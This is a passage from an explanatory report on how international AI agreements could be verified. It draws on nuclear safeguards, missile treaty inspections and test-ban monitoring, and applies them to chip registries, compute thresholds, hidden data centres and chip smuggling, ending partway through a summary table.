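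The sample size depends much more on d. If each container held 2 kg, the thief would need only four, and inspectors would have to open 106 of the 200 instead of 52. The formula also assumes that every container holds the same amount, but real containers vary, and a clever thief would empty the fullest. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* models a thief who collects a significant quantity from as few containers as possible, which makes both d and the sample size uncertain.

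A thief could instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. Half the store would then be falsified, so a sample of six would almost certainly include one of those containers, but the inspectors would have to notice that it was 10% short. They therefore combine a quick check on many containers, which catches empty ones, with a slow, precise check on a few, which catches those missing a small amount.

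### Missile inspections under three treaties

Inspectors under the INF Treaty, START I and New START checked missiles, which are single items, so they did not have to account for plutonium stuck in pipes. Each side told the other the number, locations and dimensions of its missiles of each type, then updated the list as missiles were moved or destroyed. Inspectors arrived at short notice, under escort, and mostly counted items and measured them with a tape measure.

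| Treaty | Main limits on each side | Routine inspections a year | Permanent monitors at factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 20 at first, later 15, then 10 | Yes |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads | Up to 28 | Yes |
| New START (2010) | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads | Up to 18 | No |

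The INF Treaty had the simplest count, because the permitted number was zero. Inspectors first confirmed the declared stocks and then watched both sides destroy them, more than 2,600 missiles in all. To make sure that nobody built new ones, each country let up to 30 foreign monitors live near one of its missile plants. Baker describes how they watched the fence and gates around the clock. Anything big enough to contain a banned missile had to leave through a monitored gate, where the monitors could measure, weigh or in some cases X-ray it.

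The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked from outside like the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how specialists solved this problem with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one, so their neutron patterns differed, and inspectors could tell the missiles apart without opening them.

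START I required much more paperwork, because both sides kept thousands of weapons and inspectors had to tell permitted ones from excess ones. Mayhew and colleagues note that its inspection protocol ran to 74 pages. Both governments also had to leave the radio data from their missile tests readable, because it showed how many warheads a new missile could release. The treaty let each side hide the data from 11 flights a year. Some mobile missiles needed features that made each type easy to recognise, and at agreed times crews opened the roofs of the missiles' shelters so that satellites could photograph the inside.

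New START simplified this. The two sides exchanged full lists twice a year and notified each other of changes in between, sending more than 25,000 notices by early 2023. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually a serial number, that inspectors could check against the list. Without one, a country could show the same missile at two bases, or replace a missing missile with a dummy. Ten of the 18 annual inspections took place at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived, the hosts declared how many warheads each missile at the base carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so that the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to protect their design.

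Checking even ten missiles a year could deter large-scale cheating, though it would not deter a country from putting one extra warhead on one missile. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. Ten missiles picked at random from the whole force would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 40. If the extra warheads stay in place, the chance rises to about 88% after two years and 96% after three. The counting covered only places that the other side had declared. Finding anything elsewhere was a task for satellites and spies, as it was with Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

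### Counting AI chips

The specialised chip is AI's nearest equivalent of a launcher. Baker describes a registry in which each state would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip in its territory. States would also report the machines that make such chips. The chips would be allowed only in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and scrapping sites, or in transit between them. Baker describes the registry to show that the methods exist, but does not recommend it.

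Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate items. A data centre that starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships 5,000 and scraps 3,000 should have 112,000 at the end. If inspectors find 111,000, measurement error cannot explain the missing 1,000.

Waste is again the weak point in the accounts. Chips fail, so an operator could report 3,000 as broken and then sell some of them or use them elsewhere. Baker suggests that inspectors watch the destruction, or that operators store old chips until they are obsolete. Other parts of the scheme also have nuclear precedents. Monitors at the gates of chip factories would check what leaves, instruments on the production machines would count the chips produced, and inspectors would compare a data centre's floor plan with the building.

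Inspectors visiting a data centre would choose identifiers at random from the registry, and the operator would have to produce those chips. If 1,000 of 100,000 chips are missing or altered, and the inspectors accept a 5% chance of missing them all, the sampling formula gives:

100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300

So about 300 checks would be enough, or one chip in 333. This result depends on several assumptions. The operator must not be able to predict which chips the inspectors will pick, or to bring in substitutes from another site after learning the selection. Inspectors must recognise a substitute or altered chip every time they check one. A missing chip may be easy to notice, but a small change to a circuit could take laboratory work to find. Inspectors can also only draw chips that are on the list, so this method can't detect unregistered ones.

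A larger stock requires more checks. If the same 1,000 missing chips came from a national stock of 10 million, inspectors would need about 30,000 checks. Baker also considered a larger case, with 2.5 billion chips worldwide and a violation that needed between 10,000 and 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detection would take between 58,000 and 580,000 checks a year. Baker puts the IAEA's yearly workload at around 140,000 items plus the seals, so the lower figure is well within what governments already pay for and the upper one is a few times more. Checking chips would interrupt work in the data centre. The estimate allows for that, but it dates from 2023, and idling a large cluster has become more expensive since.

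Counting every chip as one would repeat the bomber rule. A new model may do several times as much work as one from three years earlier, so a registry would have to add up performance as well as numbers. It would also have to define which chips it covers, and companies design around definitions. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which exchanged data slowly enough to stay just under the limit. The US government rewrote the rule a year later.

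A count of chips gives an upper limit on the computation a data centre could have done, but that limit is high. At 400 trillion operations a second each, the speed used in this report's earlier example of a training run, 100,000 chips reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. An inspector would need usage records to tell whether the operator spent that time training one forbidden model or running a thousand harmless jobs. Those records could perhaps come from chips that report their own activity in a form that is hard to fake.

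### How a compute threshold wears away

Governments that regulate AI have mostly chosen the training run as their unit of regulation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's frontier AI law of 2025 applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and counts later rounds of training towards the total so that a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. These laws rely largely on companies to calculate and report their own figures. A treaty could use the same unit, and developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before they start.

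Unlike 8 kg of plutonium, however, a fixed amount of compute yields better performance each year, as developers find better model designs, training methods and data. This performance per unit of calculation is called *algorithmic efficiency*. If it triples each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10²⁵, two years later. A treaty that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP to catch models of that ability would by then let developers build them using far less compute than the limit.

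Estimates of how fast AI methods are becoming more efficient vary a lot. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed for a standard image-recognition task had halved every 16 months since 2012, which is an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed halves roughly every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year, with a plausible range from 1.8 to more than 5. Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about four times a year. Gundlach and colleagues argued later in 2025 that much of the measured progress appears only in very large models and that small ones have improved far more slowly. If they are right, someone with a small hidden cluster gains less from new methods than the averages suggest.

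The erosion also changes the inspectors' work. For a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, the table shows how many chips, running for a year at the same speed as before, could train an equally capable model two years from now. It also shows how many checks would give a 95% chance of revealing that this many chips had gone missing from a registry of 100,000.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after two years | Chips that could supply it in a year | Checks needed |
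|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 38 |
| 1.7 times | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2,700 | 110 |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 880 | 340 |
| 5 times | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 320 | 930 |

Even 930 checks are manageable at a single site. But faster chips would lower the figures in the third column further, and the number of chips in the world keeps growing, so each year inspectors would have to look for a smaller theft from a larger stock.

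Baker recommends updating the threshold so that it keeps covering high-risk development as efficiency improves, but this would be hard to do. A threshold that falls by two thirds every year would soon reach universities and ordinary companies, which would have good reason to resist. Keeping the threshold fixed would also cover too many models, because the largest runs keep growing and more models would cross it, including some that are far behind the leaders and raise no concern. Negotiators could instead include in the agreement a procedure for changing the threshold, but each change would reopen the question of who gains from it, and a government that expected to lose could block it. The IAEA has been able to keep its own figures unchanged for decades, despite criticism, because physics keeps the amount of plutonium in a bomb within a fairly narrow range.

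### Rules that a chip count cannot check

Counting a country's chips does little to check compliance with some AI rules, most clearly rules against copying models. If somebody copies the weights of a finished model, a second group has the model, but the chip inventory still matches the records. Nuclear accounting works because plutonium removed from a plant leaves a shortfall in the plant's inventory.

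The second group could run the two-terabyte model described earlier on about 14 chips with 150 gigabytes of memory each. Inspectors would have to check more than 19,000 chips in a data centre of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of noticing that 14 had left. Even then, they would probably not regard so small a loss as a violation. The group could also train its copy further for a new purpose, with far less compute than the original run took. A registry could still make it hard to run millions of copies at once, because that needs a large cluster.

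A count also cannot show what a model does. Baker mentions two rules that states might want. One would require a developer to stop training a model once it reaches a certain skill at cyberattacks, and the other would require models in autonomous weapons to have had training that makes them behave predictably. If two data centres ran identical chips for the same number of days, one could obey either rule while the other broke it. Inspectors would have to test the model itself, and Fujimoto and Benz see the sharpest contrast with the missile treaties in what such tests can measure. The neutron detector gave a physical reading that experts from both countries could check against an agreed standard, but AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers are trying to read a model's purposes from its internal calculations, but Fujimoto and Benz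 judge these methods too immature to produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

Nuclear negotiators faced a similar gap with warheads in storage, which they had no agreed way to count, and New START left them out. That was tolerable because a stored warhead needs a missile or a bomber to reach its target, and the treaty limited both. Someone with a copied model needs only a few computers and an internet connection to do some kinds of harm, so limits on large clusters would constrain them much less.

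## Finding what a state hides

Registries and sampling cover only what a state has declared, and Iraq used this gap in the 1980s. It had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors went to its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel, which was in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi engineers were learning to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at the same centre and at sites the inspectors did not know about.

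### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors to undeclared sites as well. That June, soldiers kept a team waiting at a base near Fallujah while trucks left by another exit. The inspectors chased the convoy and photographed its cargo. The trucks were carrying calutrons, huge electromagnets that separate uranium isotopes. Few people expected to find any, because the United States had used calutrons for its first uranium bomb but dropped them for consuming so much electricity. Baker concludes that Iraq had come close to making nuclear weapons.

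The inspectors' agreement with Iraq, rather than carelessness, limited what they found. It covered nuclear material at known facilities and gave them very limited means of following up suspicions about anywhere else. According to Baker, experts usually say this is because the negotiators of the early 1970s expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, though these experts offer little documentary evidence. Sovereignty also mattered, since governments of the time would have thought unannounced inspections unacceptable, according to an IAEA history.

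The reform came in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its basic safeguards agreement. A state that signs must declare much more, including uranium mines, workshops for centrifuge parts, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, and the ordinary buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice. The longer list is useful even if the government lies. No country has a peaceful reason to hide a centrifuge workshop, so if somebody finds an undeclared one, there is probably a secret enrichment plant too. If the workshop is declared, inspectors can ask where its centrifuges went.

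The protocol also lets inspectors take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country. They wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the cloth for particles of uranium or plutonium, which spread through a building and are very hard to clean up. If the result leaves a question open, the inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors. The loophole is that a government can say it is unable to provide access, though it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

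States are free to decline the protocol, and many have, though more than half of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons have adopted it, especially those that use a lot of nuclear material. The IAEA does not conclude that a country has no secret facilities unless the protocol is in force there. Even then, the agency is slow to reach that conclusion. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 countries that had both agreements in force.

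### What exposed North Korea and Iran

Inspections of declared sites sometimes reveal a lie about the past. North Korea let inspectors into its declared sites in 1992 and said that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. The inspectors took samples from the equipment and waste. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and separation removes the americium, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when the separation took place. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times over several years, and had produced more than it declared. American satellite images then led the inspectors to two suspected waste stores, which North Korea refused to open. The dispute that followed ended years later with North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT.

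In 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wants to overthrow the government, publicly revealed secret nuclear work in Iran, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA then inspected and found Iran in breach of its obligations (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Western intelligence agencies discovered a second plant, dug into a mountain at Fordow. Iran reported this plant in September 2009, apparently because it knew the plant had been discovered, and the American, British and French leaders announced it a few days later.

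Trade records can help too. Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and several years later the IAEA concluded that it had "very likely" been a nuclear reactor. The evidence included a large purchase of barite, a dense mineral. Syria said it wanted the barite to shield radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. After the bombing, Syria told the supplier to stop deliveries.

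In most of these cases, the first clue came from someone other than the IAEA. Baker finds that the agency has no comprehensive way to locate undeclared sites itself and that tips from national intelligence agencies appear to be irreplaceable. The IAEA adds credibility. Other governments may doubt an accusation from a rival's spies, with good reason after the American claims about Iraq in 2003, but they find it harder to dismiss uranium particles collected by international inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues note that the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work.

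### Satellites and the test-ban network

Treaties refer to a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors as *national technical means*. Washington and Moscow used them to look for undeclared missiles, and agreed not to jam each other's satellites or hide mobile missiles under nets. Satellites can pass over a country without its permission, which made them the easiest form of monitoring to accept.

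Test bans have the best remote monitoring system, because a nuclear explosion sends signals across borders. The organisation set up for the CTBT has built a network of about 300 stations with four types of sensor. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound travelling through the oceans, and infrasound stations measure pressure waves in the air that are too low to hear. Radionuclide stations filter air and test for radioactive particles, and some also test for radioactive gases. The network operates even though the treaty has never taken effect.

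Analysts locate a nuclear test much as they locate an earthquake. An explosion produces fast compression waves and slower shear waves, and the gap between their arrivals grows with distance:

distance = gap × (v₁ × v₂) / (v₁ − v₂)

Suppose the fast waves travel at 8 km a second and the slow ones at 4.5. A gap of 97 seconds between their arrivals means the source is about 1,000 km from the station. Circles drawn at the measured distances around three stations meet at the source. In practice, computers fit the arrival times at many stations to a model of the Earth's interior, because wave speeds vary with depth and rock type. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it usually produces stronger compression waves, relative to the other waves, than an earthquake does.

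Seismic data alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear. Analysts also need radioactive traces, and they run weather models backwards to see where the air carrying them came from. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, but a station in Japan did not pick up radioactive xenon until 55 days after the February 2013 test.

### How far the track record can be trusted

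Baker reviewed how often each verification system had missed a violation. In each family of treaties, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure. For nonproliferation, this was the basic safeguards agreement combined with the Additional Protocol. For American and Soviet (later Russian) forces, it was the inspections under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. For test bans, it was the network of sensors.

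The IAEA failed to notice secret facilities that Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built under the earlier, weaker basic safeguards agreements. It also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. All of these programmes were discovered or abandoned before they produced a weapon, and no country has acquired nuclear weapons while it was a non-nuclear member of the NPT. Baker found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under basic safeguards. The states that cheated built elsewhere, apparently because they expected the accounting to detect diversion.

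However, states have made very few attempts to cheat the stronger systems. Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons programme while the Additional Protocol applied to it. The agency detected some undeclared work by sampling three sites, at least some of which other governments had pointed out. The only serious allegation of secret cheating on the three missile treaties came 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of having tested a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate in that case but calls the timing ambiguous.

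The network detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, but it could still miss a large share of violations. If a system misses a share m of violations, the chance that it catches six in a row is (1 − m)⁶, which is still 5% when m is 39%. North Korea also announced its tests, so they provide little evidence of how well the network would detect a small, muffled explosion that a state kept secret.

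Nobody can count the nuclear programmes that stayed secret, but Baker gives two reasons to think few secret programmes have succeeded. First, a bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, and of the ten states that have had nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. Second, new governments tend to reveal their predecessors' secrets. The first reason is weaker for AI, because a country could use a secret model for cyberattacks or to speed up its own research, and would benefit more from staying quiet.

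### The signs of a hidden data centre

To find a hidden data centre, outsiders can look for the building, its electricity supply, its cooling, its staff and purchases of specialised equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how these signs weaken as a facility shrinks. It measures size in H100-equivalents, multiples of the performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

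| H100-equivalents | Electricity | Cooling visible from outside | Similar facilities worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, odd on a building of 2,000 m² | 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hotels and hospitals | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and millions of other commercial customers |

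By this estimate, satellites can reliably detect facilities down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. The estimate rests on one open project, a program that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a determined state could perhaps hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult.

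At the speed assumed in earlier sections, ten thousand chips would be enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, in under ten months. A thousand chips would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about the same time.

Electricity meters would be of limited help in finding hidden data centres. Unlike most businesses, a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone. A state could also generate its own power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much.

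The electrical signal is also getting weaker. The same work estimates that the computation chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes a 10 MW facility to train today will take a facility of about 0.4 MW in two years, which would look like any other commercial building.

Construction and purchases leave a paper trail. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has mapped large data centres using land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and aerial pictures of cooling equipment. In one entry quoted by 404 Media, analysts judged that 110,000 chips were running at a site because its turbines looked connected, little construction was going on around them, and Elon Musk had posted about it. The map covered about 15% of the world's AI computing power in November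 2025. That figure is a poor guide to what a treaty could achieve. Inspectors could find a larger share, because Epoch AI was looking for the largest sites and had no powers of inspection, or a smaller one, because hardly anyone was hiding the sites it mapped.

Sales records reveal more. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could name the owners of 15.7 million of some 20.2 million AI chips. Many of the rest probably belong to known companies too, so about a million might have no known owner. That would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips each.

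Advocates of a treaty are more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a verified deal between the United States and China, which assumes that the two governments could use customer records to find 98.5% of existing chips. Even if that is right, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips would remain unaccounted for. The plan's answer, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, is that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This works as long as the open projects keep advancing, but under a complete halt a secret project would only have to pass the level at which they had stopped.

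People are the hardest part of a secret project to control. Builders, technicians and researchers can reveal it, and if it hires leading AI researchers, their former colleagues will notice that they have left. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) nevertheless warns that the available methods would struggle to detect a data centre that was well hidden, for example underwater, and had strict security.

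### Clusters scattered over many buildings

A developer could also avoid using one large site. In distributed training, small groups of chips in different places each work through part of the data and exchange their results over the internet. Engineers normally avoid this because internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data centre.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superhuman AI, found this gap in its own draft treaty. The draft required registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. It also forbade connecting smaller clusters to train a model together, but an inspector who found one of these clusters would have struggled to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes limiting the total memory of an unregistered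 cluster as well as its speed. A cheat would then have to spread a large training run over many more sites.

MIRI thinks such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites and some of them would talk. That is plausible for a company acting against its own government, but less convincing for a state that can put the equipment in army barracks and threaten anyone who speaks. The cost of cheating this way is also uncertain, because the calculations come from a simulation that extends published experiments to untested scales.

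### Chip smuggling as a test of tracking

Because so few companies make advanced AI chips, an agreement could require every new chip to be tracked from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors would then only have to search for chips made before the agreement. American export controls on chips for China give some idea of how hard tracking is.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

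The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed servers on to China. In another case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a discrepancy similar to a gap in a nuclear plant's accounts. Most of the allegations are unproven, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China.

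The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research group, found 132 listings on three Chinese websites. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though the group calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Any estimate of the total depends on how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of it, a guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. If all the alleged cases were real, the total would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%. Epoch AI's upper limit is below 3 million because it discounts doubtful cases and averages the two methods. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk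 estimated 452,000, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both estimates borrow from an earlier one by CNAS.

Another check is to compare two countries' customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries sometimes record the same shipment differently, for example when it passes through a third country, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

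Tracking should work better than this under a treaty, because China would have agreed to help instead of tolerating smuggling, and each chip would have a registered location. But hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips would already be in the country, and inspectors would depend on China to declare them. If it declared only 90% of Epoch AI's central estimate, the other 66,000 chips could fill six clusters, each about the smallest size that satellites can find.

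### A global monitoring network and its weak points

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a permanent system for noticing such clusters. The article came out of an April 2026 workshop run by the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control institute at Uppsala University, and draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties nearly always inspect each other. Treaties with many members use an international body about ten times as often, and these bodies rely far more on cameras and other remote equipment than states inspecting each other do.

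The proposed organisation would run a Global AI Monitoring Network modelled partly on the test-ban sensors. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, plus readings that companies supply voluntarily. The organisation would inspect sites when something looked wrong or a member asked for an inspection, and would routinely visit the biggest facilities.

The most unusual feature of the proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues is that an anomaly in the data would automatically start an inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets any member demand an inspection that the accused state can't refuse, but they observe that states don't make formal challenges of this kind when the suspect has a powerful protector.

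They acknowledge several difficulties. Inspectors would have to judge whether an AI capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a banned chemical. Qualified inspectors would be hard to recruit, because existing agencies pay inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. The inspection rules would also need constant revision because AI changes so fast. They leave aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to such a treaty.

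A more basic problem is that grid data and company readings come from the country under suspicion, which could falsify them or run its hidden cluster on a separate generator. Chip exports are better evidence because the seller's country records them too, although the Malaysian figures show how far two countries' records can differ. Nuclear tests are easier to verify independently, since North Korea cannot stop the seismic waves from a test from reaching stations in other countries.

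False alarms would also be a burden. If the network watched 30,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each year, inspectors would make 300 pointless visits. That is manageable, given that the IAEA carries out 2,900 inspections a year. But to find clusters of 100 chips, the network would have to watch ordinary businesses as well. If it watched a million buildings, the same error rate would lead to 10,000 pointless visits a year.

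Governments have resisted automatic inspections even for suspected nuclear explosions. Under the CTBT, inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious signal only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's executive council approved. An explosion is much easier to recognise than a forbidden training run, so states would probably demand at least as much control over inspections of their data centres.

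## Inspecting without giving away secrets

Inspectors who reach the right building may learn too much there. In Coe and Vaynman's model, arms control is rare because whatever proves compliance can also help an attacker. Nuclear specialists found several ways to confirm one fact about a weapon while seeing little else. Treaties adopted the simple methods, such as covers and fences. Scientists demonstrated more sophisticated methods that no treaty has used, and the proposals for checking AI mostly resemble those.

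### Covers, fences and gates

Under *managed access*, a host lets inspectors into a sensitive place but controls what they see. Mayhew and colleagues note that the INF Treaty gave inspectors managed access to the missile bases and support facilities each side had listed. Under the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, a host may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present. It may also ask inspectors to pick a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to resolve inspectors' suspicions another way.

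Even a simple cover can cause disputes. During warhead counts on Russian missiles under START I, the United States complained that some covers were too large for inspectors to be sure how many warheads were underneath.

The INF Treaty let each side keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's plants, but they could not go in. From July 1988, American monitors lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet monitors lived beside a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25, so the Americans needed to know which missile was in each canister that left the plant. They could have eight canisters a year opened, and they installed an X-ray machine, CargoScan, to check the others. Soviet officials worried about what else the images would show. In March 1990, before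 the two sides had agreed how to operate the machine, the plant shipped missiles without letting the monitors X-ray them, and the governments had to negotiate rules for its use.

Guarding a gate works well for missiles because they are too big to leave any other way. An AI model's weights can leave a data centre through a cable, so inspectors doing a comparable job would have to monitor the network.

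### Measurements that end in a yes or no

Counting warheads does not show that they are real. A government that promised to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over dummies and keep the originals. Inspectors could detect the dummies by measuring radiation, because plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. But a detailed measurement also reveals information about the warhead's design.

An *information barrier* is a sealed device that takes a detailed reading of an object but shows inspectors only the conclusions. A detector records the object's gamma rays, and a computer in the same box checks, for example, whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum. The device then shows a green or red light for each question and erases the reading.

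The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, for a plan to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under international monitoring. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian visitors a system that tested six properties of a plutonium object. The monitoring plan never took effect. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together and practised with radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, since Norway has no nuclear weapons and is not allowed to learn how to make them.

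It is hard for both sides to trust the measuring device, because a host that built it might hide a switch that turns the light green for a dummy warhead, and inspectors who built it might make it secretly store the reading. One remedy is to make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose which one to use and which to take home and dismantle. The device that has measured a warhead never leaves the host's site.

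### Comparing warheads without learning the design

A computer inside the barrier still holds the secret for a moment. In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records it. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing beyond that. Their statement is that two warheads are the same. With invented numbers, the method works as follows:

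1. The inspectors obtain a reference warhead that they trust, for instance by picking a missile at random from a base where it is ready for launch.
2. The host prepares two identical sets of detectors. Each detector is a container of gel in which passing neutrons leave bubbles, so it has no electronics to tamper with.
3. The host secretly gives each detector a starting number of bubbles. If the genuine design would add 300 bubbles at a certain position, the host starts that detector at 700.
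4. The inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the reference and which behind the warhead under test.
5. A neutron source shines through both objects, and the inspectors count the bubbles.

If the warheads match, every detector ends at about 1,000, whatever the design. The counts vary by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), and the host varies the starting numbers so that even this variation reveals nothing.

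Suppose the second warhead is a dummy that adds 400 bubbles where a real one adds 300. Its detector will end at about 1,100, exceeding the expected count of 1,000 by three times the normal scatter. The host could start one detector at 600 to hide this, but the inspectors have an even chance of putting that detector behind the genuine warhead, where it would end at 900. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, the host has a 97% chance of being caught.

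The protocol depends on the reference being genuine. It also protects the secret only when the two objects match and are in exactly the same position, since any mismatch leaves a pattern in the counts. Sébastien Philippe, Glaser, Goldston and a colleague tested the protocol in 2016 with small cubes of steel and aluminium. No treaty has used it on a warhead.

### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

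By the late 1980s the Threshold Test Ban Treaty had gone unratified for more than a decade, partly because the US government distrusted seismic estimates of Soviet tests. The American and Soviet governments agreed to try a different method at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

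The American method measured a bomb's yield with a cable in a hole about 11 metres from the shaft that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, while instruments on the surface sent electrical pulses down it and timed their echoes from the crushed end. A bigger explosion shortens the cable faster, so the yield can be calculated from the timing. The cable could also pick up electrical signals that reveal something about the bomb, so the two sides later wrote rules that allowed the host to install a device to block them.

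Both sides had measured the yields of the experiment's two explosions up close, so seismologists could use those measurements to correct their own estimates. By June 1990, negotiators had turned the procedures into a protocol that allowed cable measurements of tests planned above 50 kilotons and inspections of those above 35 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0 that September, and it took effect in December. The two countries hardly needed the protocol afterwards, because the Soviet Union had held its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

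| Method | What inspectors learn | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Covers over warheads | How many warheads a missile carries | Treaty use: START I, New START |
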